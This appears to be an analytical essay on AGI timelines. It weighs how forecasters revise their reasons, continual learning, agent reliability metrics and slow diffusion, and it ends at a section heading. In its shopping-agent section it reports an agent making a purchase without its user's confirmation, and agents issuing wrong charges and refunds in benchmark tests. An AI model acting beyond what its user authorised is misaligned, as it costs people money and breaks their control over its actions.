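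People who underrate benchmark progress do not always have the longest timelines. Superforecasters did worse than experts in Todd's comparison of benchmark forecasts. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Critics who attribute long timelines to poor benchmark forecasting have to account for this.

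A former contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition, lost money betting that no AI would win gold there before 2027. The bet was lost twenty months before the deadline. When the contestant mentioned this to a sceptic in an online discussion, the sceptic answered that the record was very different for practical work, where optimists had been wrong for years about self-driving cars and factory robots. Todd's own scorecard gives this answer some support, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026.

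### Patel's reply

In December 2025 Patel defended changing the test, in an essay that Grilo (2026) reposted in full as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He granted that the complaint about goalposts is "often fair". But he wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. AI developers had since solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he had thought would be enough to produce AGI. Yet no model had passed his AGI test of automating 95% of knowledge work. He argued that the rational response is to conclude that "there's more to intelligence and labor than I previously realized".

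The logic is sound as far as it goes. If a condition is met and the expected effect does not follow, the condition was not sufficient. It is much less clear what the forecaster should believe next, because the models may lack something else or the effect may just be late. Patel, who blames the models, called slow diffusion "cope" and argued that companies would take on truly human-like AI faster than they hire people. But someone who thinks adoption takes decades can accept everything he says about his 2020 mistake without looking for a missing ability in the models.

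Forecasters can also name a requirement that turns out to be unnecessary. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that industry opinion in the autumn of 2025 drew heavily on Patel's interviews, in which guests said AI could not do significant jobs until it became far more reliable, learned continually or changed in some other major way. That October, Karpathy called agents "slop". Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool, and tens of thousands of programmers were letting Anthropic's Claude complete sizeable projects on its own.

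As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. His best explanation is that developers used more data and computation until models made so few errors at each step that delegating work to them saved time. This is evidence that useful programming agents don't require continual learning. It is much weaker evidence against Patel's claim about whole jobs, since Wiblin found that models were still poor at running a business.

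### What a fallen obstacle should change

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a forecaster should learn from such a case. Suppose a sceptic names an obstacle, X, and gives a 30% chance of transformative AI within ten years. The sceptic also gives a 50% chance that X is the last obstacle, and treats the two questions as independent. AI overcomes X in year five, but transformative AI has still not arrived by year seven.

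Bayes' rule says to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to what actually happened, and then to rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The chances here are as follows:

- If X is the last obstacle and takes more than ten years, it cannot fall in the first five, so the chance is zero.
- If every obstacle falls within ten years, X has a 50% chance of falling in the first five.
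- If other obstacles remain and at least one takes longer than ten years, X may itself be quick or slow, so its chance of falling in the first five is 25%.
- Two further years without a transformation have a 20% chance if X was the last obstacle, an 80% chance if the others will also fall within the ten years, and a 100% chance if they will not.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After X falls | After two years without the effect |
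|---|---|---|---|
| X is the last obstacle; short timelines | 15% | 32% | 9% |
| X is the last obstacle; long timelines | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Other obstacles remain; short timelines | 15% | 32% | 37% |
| Other obstacles remain; long timelines | 35% | 37% | 54% |
| **Total for short timelines** | **30%** | **63%** | **46%** |
| **Total for X as the last obstacle** | **50%** | **32%** | **9%** |

(The percentages are rounded, so some columns do not add up exactly.)

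The missing effect lowers confidence in short timelines from 63% to 46%, still well above the original 30%. Belief that X was the last obstacle falls much further, from 50% to 9%. The sceptic can still think long timelines slightly more likely, but cannot reasonably be as sure of them as before. Patel is right that the account of what work requires should change most, though confidence in long timelines should also change, as his critics say.

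The result depends heavily on what the sceptic expected at the start. Suppose another sceptic also began at 30% but was already 95% sure that X was not the last obstacle, and thought X equally likely to fall early whether timelines were short or long. That person's probability of short timelines rises only to 31% when X falls, and ends at 26%. For this forecaster, the same events are mild evidence for long timelines. An outsider who only hears both people say "X was never the real problem" cannot tell which of them is entitled to say it, unless they wrote down their expectations beforehand.

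Repeated mistakes should also affect how much a forecaster trusts the next requirement. Patel listed three things he had wrongly thought sufficient. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes complete ignorance about the success rate, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). With no successes in three attempts, that gives a one-in-five chance that a fourth candidate, such as continual learning, will be sufficient. The three attempts were hardly independent, so the number is only a rough guide. It also isn't evidence for either side, because someone who is bad at naming requirements may overlook real obstacles or list imaginary ones.

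### Four tests of a legitimate revision

The calculation suggests four questions to ask when someone changes their reasons and keeps their conclusion:

1. **Did they withdraw the old claim?** The hypothesis that X was both the last obstacle and more than ten years away is dead once X falls. A person who held it should say so.
2. **Could the new claim fail?** If any future success can leave it standing, it will never lose probability the way the old claim did, and it tells readers nothing about what to expect.
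3. **Did they state the new claim before the evidence came in?** This separates the forecaster who may stay near 30% from the one who has to move.
4. **Did their confidence or dates move?** A sceptic who had thought X important, and expected it to last, should be less sure of long timelines once it has fallen.

These are tests of how somebody reasons. A person could fail all of them and turn out to be right about the date.

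Patel does well on most of them, though he is an awkward representative of the sceptics because he expected AGI within "the next decade or two". He plainly withdrew his old view, but he was recalling what he thought in 2020, so readers have to take his word for how certain he would have been. He had also moved his dates later earlier in 2025. That is the right direction for someone who had thought that solving these problems would be enough, since the main news for him is that the expected effect has not appeared.

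He also predicted how he would next revise his view. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars from their models, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He would then say that AI also needed "X, Y, and Z". He thought some company would probably release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

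Much of this could be proved wrong, for example if progress on continual learning stalled or if AI automated nearly all knowledge work by 2030. But he hasn't specified "X, Y, and Z", so he can fill them in later with whatever turns out to be missing. AI could also very easily fall short of automating "all knowledge work", so his own 95% threshold would be a fairer test. In the earlier essay, he expected a solution to continual learning to bring a sudden jump in value. By December he was describing gradual progress without "runaway gains", which is more plausible but harder to disprove.

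Marcus is the less favourable case, at least in his lists of failures. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from early 2025, traces three of these lists. In January 2020 Marcus published easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong and called the results "a clear sign" that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 could answer most of the questions. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of them. In early 2025 he found mistakes in ChatGPT's answers to a third set and called belief in AGI an example of "the madness of crowds".

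Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which lacked OpenAI's newer reasoning models. Among other things, he asked for a table of all the US states with their population, area and median household income. The free model left out several states, while the reasoning model o1 listed all fifty. The post is a quick check by a critic, who replaced one question with a similar one after running out of patience. The critic also accepts that Marcus was right that agents did not yet work well.

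Marcus deserves credit for making claims that could fail, and many of them did. The conclusion he drew from those failures is harder to defend. If wrong answers in 2020 were a clear sign that the field needed a different approach, right answers had to be at least some sign that it did not. An observation can count against a hypothesis only if its absence would have counted at least a little in favour. The right answers could still be weaker evidence than the wrong ones. Similarly, an applicant who cannot add is almost certainly not an accountant, but being able to add is only slight evidence that an applicant is one.

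Marcus has instead played down the successes. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that strong benchmark results are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. That is reasonable in itself, but it does not explain why poor results on a few simple questions had been considered so informative.

Marcus's record on withdrawing old claims is mixed. He has admitted particular mistakes, but commenters on the forum post disagreed about how he reacts when challenged. One had found him willing to accept corrections that came without an attack, while another described several frustrating exchanges. His confidence has changed little. In an October 2025 lecture quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said he had heard people promise for 25 years to solve the problem next year with a bit more data. He gave the lecture before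 the agents of December 2025, so it isn't evidence of how he responded to them. But when Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed in 2026, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

Marcus was writing about unreliability long before the recent gains, so his argument about reliability is mostly not a retreat. The accusation does apply to his use of particular failures as evidence against the whole method.

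Williams remains a sceptic without defending the failed claims. He says a responsible sceptic does not deny what AI can do or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. He disputes only how fast and how far AI will change the world, and admits that none of his own side's arguments is decisive. However, he wrote this in November 2026, when the capability claims had become very hard to defend.

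### Optimists revise too

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. They did not do so on any large scale. Newport recounts in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents were impressive at programming, but nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work, and ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Karpathy suggested speaking of the "Decade of the Agent" instead of the year of the agent. Newport concluded in January 2026 that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. At the same time, programmers were discovering how much the newest agents could do.

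Other optimists have made their revisions easier to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described a rapid advance to superintelligence during 2027 and included figures for progress along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared those figures with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Counting each prediction separately had already given a mean of 75% in the first version, but they thought that was a worse measure. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team moved its estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032.

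This is a good revision by the four tests, since the authors published the numbers in advance, graded them and changed their dates. It is also easier to judge than a change of reasons. Optimists tend to keep their reasons and postpone the date, which anyone can see. When sceptics change their reasons but keep a distant date, it may be decades before anyone can tell whether the date was wrong.

Optimists can also change the test by making it easier. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that recent claims that AGI has arrived do this. They cite a 2007 definition that required robust success across a wide range of environments, and say later writers weakened it to high benchmark scores or a share of economically useful work. In an extreme example reported by R&D World, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AI had achieved AGI, by which he meant an agent that could create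 a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

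## The view that models still lack abilities that jobs require

Huang's two remarks are consistent if making one popular app takes less ability than running a company. Many people with long timelines make a similar distinction between single tasks and whole jobs. In their view, people still make the capability argument, but now about whole jobs instead of single tasks, many of which models now do well. Jobs require abilities that tests of separate tasks don't measure. The two they name most often are learning from experience and getting things right nearly every time.

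In his December 2025 essay, which Grilo reposted, Patel wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. A missing ability would explain both observations. Slow adoption would too, though Patel rejects that explanation.

### Learning on the job

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes alone. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never practised, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker piece. None of the students improves, even though the notes get better each time. Patel thinks users of a model are in this teacher's position because they can only keep rewriting the instructions.

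Patel accepted that models learn something within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and explained why, its suggestions for the next paragraph were good. The model lost that understanding when the session ended, and summaries preserve only part of it. Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries, and afterwards it often undid an improvement that he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

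By December Patel was writing about how AI developers compensate for this by paying experts to write problems with worked answers and buying simulated workplaces in which a model practises using a browser or building a financial spreadsheet. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He also infers from the spending that developers expect models to keep generalising poorly. That inference is weak, because a company that expected human-like learners in five years would still want to have products to sell this year.

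His best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had long timelines, and the others asked her what AI would struggle with. She said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning and that developers could easily train a model to do it.

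Patel does not dispute that, but he argues that somebody would have to build a training process for the way this particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. The biologist needed no such process, and employers value people partly because they pick up such skills from a few remarks and some practice.

The argument is weaker for skills that many workplaces share. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model to recognise the cells costs $20,000 and saves the biologist $10 worth of time each working day. In one laboratory, the training would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to pay for itself. If a thousand laboratories could use the same model, the training would pay for itself in two working days. Patel agrees that it makes sense to train common skills once, such as using a browser, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job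 consists of skills specific to one company.

The time and money needed to teach a model matter as much as the number of users. If the biologist could get good results by showing a model twenty labelled pictures at the start of a session, she would spend a few minutes instead of $20,000. But she might still have to do this for dozens of small judgements every day, and at some point doing the work herself would be easier.

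Patel also considers the reply that developers only need to automate AI research, because the automated researchers will then work out how to make models learn. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. But researchers do not need to have an ability to discover how to build it, just as aircraft designers do not need to be able to fly.

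### Patel's dates and the replies to him

Patel based his even-odds dates on rough historical analogies. He thought computer use in 2025 was at about the stage language had reached with GPT-2. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so he chose 2028 for the tax agent. For learning on the job he chose 2032, seven years ahead, noting that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

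He also argued that the wait could be much longer. Developers had been more than quadrupling the computation they used for training each year, and he did not think there would be enough chips, electricity or money to continue this beyond 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, so the chance of AGI in any given year would fall sharply. If models still lacked continual learning by then, he thought the world could look fairly normal into the 2040s. This part of his argument most supports long timelines, though it depends on a forecast about computing power as well as on continual learning.

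His prediction that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026 is hard to score, because he expected them to decide what to call continual learning. Wiblin saw no real progress on the problem. Narayanan was also unimpressed by the published research. In a July keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that it mostly tries to stop models from forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. People, by contrast, can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it. AI companies may still have made advances that they haven't published.

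*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, replies to the June essay and so does not address the macrophage example. Mowshowitz agreed that models did not learn continually but thought users could work around much of the problem. Patel could give the model a collection of his past edits at the start of each session. A programmer could write the reason for an optimisation into the code itself, where the model would see it before removing anything. Users could also give a model far longer notes than any saxophone student could absorb, and restart it from the same state as often as they liked.

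Mowshowitz also compared these efforts with what it takes to train people. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four of residency, and in many other jobs new employees bring in less money than they cost for years. Few companies would invest that much in adapting a model that a better one will soon replace. If progress stalled, however, the investment would start to make sense, so he expected even the models of 2025 to have a transformational impact eventually. This contradicts Patel's estimate that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear in a stall.

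Mowshowitz thought tax work would divide into small steps that a person or another AI could check, which would make the agent easier to train. He also thought people overrate human accountants, noting that those at a prestigious firm had once left his city tax off a return. He was inclined to bet against both of Patel's dates because he expected the abilities to arrive sooner.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose response Mowshowitz reprinted, shared Patel's date of about 2032 for very large changes but disagreed about how models could learn. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that training by trial and reward could do the same. Models were worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree that developers were already reducing.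 He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most tasks. Programming agents could not match a person given three hours, and he thought this was usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own.

The programming agents that impressed Karpathy six months later support Greenblatt on this last point, since they became much more useful without learning continually. They support Mowshowitz's workarounds less strongly. Software is mostly text, and its developers already write down much of what a newcomer needs to know, so a model can start each session with good notes. Patel himself expected summaries to work better in programming than elsewhere. A job like his editor's would test the disagreement more fairly, because most of the knowledge it requires concerns one person's taste and nobody has written it down.

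### Why small error rates matter

Continual learning and reliability are connected, because an employee who learns from mistakes makes fewer of them. But a system can be reliable without learning anything new, as a calculator is. Many people who doubt that AI will soon take over whole jobs stress reliability more than continual learning.

The tax return showed how a 1% error rate adds up over a hundred decisions. The table extends that calculation to lower error rates and longer tasks, again treating errors as independent:

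| Success at each step | 100 steps without an error | 1,000 steps without an error | Steps at which the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Engineers call each 9 in such a success rate a "nine", so 99.9% is three nines. Karpathy claims that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. In a post in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who carried out a large study of agents, likewise think going from 90% to 99% reliability will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

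In the table, each added nine makes the tasks the agent can manage about ten times longer, even though it removes only a tenth as many errors as the nine before it. If every nine takes the same amount of work, and developers put in the same amount each year, the length of those tasks will grow exponentially. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in about 23 months, which would correspond to one more nine roughly every two years. Karpathy's rule and the trend that optimists cite could therefore describe the same progress. People who accept both can still disagree about how many nines a job requires.

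Repairing errors helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 99% of steps right at first, then catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step. People rely heavily on this kind of repair, for example when they proofread an e-mail. But an undetected mistake early in a task can cause more mistakes later.

### Ord's half-life for agents

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR reported the original time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one at 50%. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used the idea of compounding errors to model METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he asked what it means for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, if the longer task is just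 two shorter ones in a row.

He answers that the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does with time, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

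If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/T. The length that the agent completes with probability p is then T × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For 80% success, this is 0.322 × T, and the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. The last column below gives Ord's estimates of how long an agent's horizon at each success rate would lag behind its 50% horizon if horizons doubled every seven months.

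| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 4 h 49 min | Years behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 93 minutes | about 1 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 44 minutes | about 2 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes | about 4 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 seconds | about 6 |

The constant-failure-rate model fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the original data, fairly well. Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model fits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, much less well. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than about 80%.

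Between these two models, the 50% horizon became almost five times longer while the 80% horizon less than doubled. This could fairly be read as evidence that reliability was falling behind, but the lag did not last. By April 2026, the best 80% horizon had reached three hours, according to Todd's comparison of forecasts with outcomes. Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Over METR's original series, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%.

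### What the mismatch shows

One constant failure rate for all tasks clearly does not describe Opus 4.5. One possible explanation is that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because it makes most of its fatal mistakes early. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord himself came to this view in February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data.

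But tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, which could produce the same result. Suppose that 40% of tasks at every length are hard and 60% are easy, and that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 20 hours on the easy ones. The agent would then succeed on about 80% of 27-minute tasks and 51% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. These success rates are almost exactly what METR estimated for Opus 4.5, even though the agent's failure rate never changes during a task. Most of the agent's failures on short tasks would be on hard ones, and it would rarely complete a long task unless the task was easy.

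Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves a general version for the kind of curve METR uses. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce the curve exactly. The ratio of 0.09 is therefore not evidence either way about what happens within a task. METR also derives both horizons from a single fitted curve, so they are not two separate measurements.

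Running the same task more than once helps distinguish between these explanations. If an agent finds some tasks of a given length easy and others nearly impossible, repeated attempts at a task will usually have the same result. If all tasks of that length are equally hard for it, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated attempts by the same model at the same METR task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Tasks of the same length evidently vary a lot in difficulty.

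Using these repeated attempts, Zhao found no good evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed against a falling or constant rate, which would be consistent with mistakes building up. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The paper is a recent preprint by one author, who says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and programming. The proof about mixtures follows from older results in statistics and seems more secure than the reanalysis, which depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

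Employers can already use an agent that does well on a fixed set of tasks, if someone can identify those tasks in advance. If an agent's mistakes build up on every long task, employers have to supervise it throughout or divide the job into shorter pieces.

Humans may follow a different pattern again. Ord noted that people in METR's tests succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. He suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though he warned that mixing the results of stronger and weaker participants would have a similar effect.

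### Measuring reliability directly

Time horizons measure only whether an agent succeeds, so a serious failure counts the same as a harmless one, and an agent gets no credit for warning that it is unsure. Average accuracy also leaves out consistency. Narayanan's keynote compares two hypothetical agents that both score 70% on a benchmark. One does the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, so a company can use it for those tasks. The other fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision.

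To measure the difference, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The February draft covered 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months. The paper used two benchmarks: GAIA, in which a general assistant answers questions by browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. It included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

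Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail on purpose and asked each agent how confident it was in its work. From the results they calculated 12 metrics in four groups:

- consistency: whether repeated attempts have the same result, follow a similar path and cost about the same
- robustness: whether performance survives rewording, faults and changes of format
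- predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm this does

They left safety out of the overall score, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

According to their post, reliability had improved only modestly over the 18 months, while accuracy had improved substantially. Scores for outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, ranged from 30% to 75%. That range may not be exactly right, because an earlier preprint misstated the calculation, according to the published paper.

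These percentages are easy to misread, because a consistency score of 36% could belong to an agent that gets every task right four times out of five. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 100%, as do five failures, while three successes out of five score only 4%. An agent that tossed a fair coin would average 20% over five attempts, because it would sometimes get the same result several times by luck.

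The published version, from the summer of 2026, covers 15 models over 24 months, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and reaches much the same conclusion. Narayanan said that July that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

The separate metrics did not all improve. Agents' average confidence came much closer to their average success rate, especially for Claude models, and the newest models broke fewer rules. Agents also coped well with failing tools. But on the GAIA benchmark, agents did not get better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest models got worse at it. Rewording an instruction still lowered performance in many cases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones,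 perhaps because larger models know more ways of approaching a task.

The overall score probably makes progress look slower than a user would experience it, partly because it counts consistent failure as consistency. If a model fails all five attempts at every task and its successor succeeds in four out of five, outcome consistency falls from 100% to 36%, yet nobody would prefer the older model. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics this way to keep reliability separate from accuracy. That is reasonable for diagnosing an agent's faults, but less suited to judging how close agents are to doing a job. The share of tasks that an agent gets right on all five attempts would be a better measure for that.

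Many models were also already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which left little room for improvement. The researchers say that their tests covered only a few of the disruptions that agents meet in real work. They also used only one simple setup for each benchmark and have yet to test systems such as Claude Code, in which software around the model does much of the checking.

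### Three ways the researchers could be wrong

In their post, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt their view that reliability will remain a barrier unless developers work on it separately. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked them to suit their conclusion, but other reasonable choices might show faster progress.

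They also accept that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. A company may be able to tolerate completely unpredictable errors if they happen only 1% of the time. For agents acting alone where the stakes are high, they think accuracy would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they do not think agents based on language models are on course to reach that. Most jobs, however, do not involve acting alone where the stakes are high. Mowshowitz's accountants were presumably well below 99.999% accurate, and they stayed in business because clients and tax authorities catch many mistakes. Most work is already organized so that fallible people can do it, and some of those arrangements would also help fallible agents.

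Their last reason is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their own data continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They reject this projection because they expect each additional nine of reliability to be as hard as the previous one, but that doesn't determine how long each nine takes. If each took two years, as Ord's model implies for a seven-month doubling time, three more would take about six years, which is well short of decades.

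### Ability or engineering problem

The researchers' three doubts lead to a more basic disagreement about what reliability is. It could be an ability like any other, which grows as developers train better models, or a separate engineering problem that they have to solve for each kind of work, much as carmakers did with brakes. The post calls this the "gazillion-dollar question".

If reliability is an ability, horizons at 80%, 95% and 99% success should all grow at about the same rate, with the stricter ones a few years behind. Each major new model should also make fewer errors, even in jobs that nobody trained it for. Long timelines would then need another argument, because a fixed delay of four or six years would not turn a forecast of years into one of decades. The reliability argument would also be the old capability argument with a higher required success rate, and the record of models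 overcoming obstacles sooner than expected would count against it.

If reliability is a separate engineering problem, progress should be uneven and depend on deliberate effort. Agents built for one narrow job should become dependable long before general ones, and a new model should not change much until someone has tested it and built checks around it. Every industry would need its own tests and checks. A timeline of decades would be more plausible, although the delay would come from the amount of work and not from any limit on what AI can do.

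The evidence is mixed on whether reliability is an ability or an engineering problem. Time horizons at 50% and 80% success have nearly identical doubling times, which suggests an ability. So does Wiblin's account of programming agents, which became useful once general improvements had made errors at each step rare enough. But Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure horizons at 95% success confidently, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues at the levels that unsupervised work requires. The Princeton results make reliability look more like an engineering problem. Calibration and rule-following improved, which the researchers tentatively attribute to deliberate training, while consistency hardly improved and sometimes got worse in larger models.

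Both could be true at different levels of reliability. General training may raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 95%, after which the remaining errors come from oddities of a particular job that only people who know the job can find. Self-driving cars seem to have developed in roughly this way, with impressive demonstrations years before they carried paying passengers. If agents follow the same pattern, the date when a model can help with most jobs may be a poor guide to when it can do them alone.

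An unreliable agent is more useful when a person checks its work. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can reject a bad change before it causes harm, which is why coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable. When an agent issues refunds on its own, no one reviews its decisions first. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. On this view, unreliable AI can still have large effects, but people stay in the jobs because its work has to be checked.

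### The reliable shopping agent

Narayanan has described an agent that would change his mind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, he and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed how to get an early look at future agents. Cotra asked about an agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it checked every action three times. Narayanan said such an agent would be "super convincing", since he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He had seen nothing to suggest that developers could build one simply by using more computation.

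The test is useful because it separates reliability from price and adoption. If an agent passed, that would show that the remaining obstacles were commercial. If a well-funded team kept failing, that would suggest that models still lacked some ability the job requires.

Using more computation to repeat a task helps only if the agent's errors vary between attempts. If an agent gets each task right 80% of the time, with independent errors, running it five times and taking the majority answer raises its accuracy to 94%. If it always gets the same 80% of tasks right and fails on the rest, repetition leaves its accuracy at 80%. Repeated attempts usually had the same result in the METR data, which suggests that many failures are consistent. A different check, such as comparing the order with the customer's list before paying, might still catch some of them.

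It is unclear whether any agent would pass Cotra's test today, and early attempts went badly. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking its user to confirm it, which the Washington Post reported under a headline about a dozen eggs for $31. In the Princeton team's tests on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation among models released up to mid-2026. In July 2026, Narayanan said that an agent could be general-purpose, fully automated or trusted with high stakes, but that developers could so far achieve only two of the three. Grocery shopping hardly counts as high stakes, so an agent could pass the test without refuting his claim.

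A convincing pass would also require a long run of purchases without a serious mistake, not just a good demonstration. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one purchase out of a thousand still has about a 5% chance of making 3,000 purchases without one. To show with the usual 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below one in a thousand, a team would therefore need about 3,000 purchases in a row without a serious mistake. For one in 100,000, the strictest level that the Princeton researchers mention, it would need about 300,000. Cotra and Narayanan did not say how reliable the agent would have to be. Unless someone settles that in advance, the two sides could watch the same agent shop and still disagree about whether it had passed.

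## The view that adoption sets the pace, whatever models can do

Arvind Narayanan doubts that developers can soon build a reliable shopping agent, but that is not his only reason for forecasting slow change. In a conversation with Cotra, he predicted that AI would affect the rest of the world gradually no matter what happened inside AI companies. He and Kapoor explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They expect the transformation to take decades and call this their median outcome, though they give no probabilities.

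By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones. Such AI would be transformative, so they disagree with people who have short timelines mainly about when and how it will arrive.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan call the development of new AI methods "invention" and the development of products that use them "innovation". Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require new laws, new norms or differently organised firms.

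In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan applies these stages to programming. Researchers invented large language models, companies built code editors around them, and individuals began to make simple apps. In the last stage, people would have software tailored closely to their own needs.

A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the steps that follow. Diffusion can be especially slow because many organisations often have to change together. In September 2025 the two published a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow diffusion can also slow the technology's development, because developers learn what to fix from users.

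### Where mistakes are dangerous

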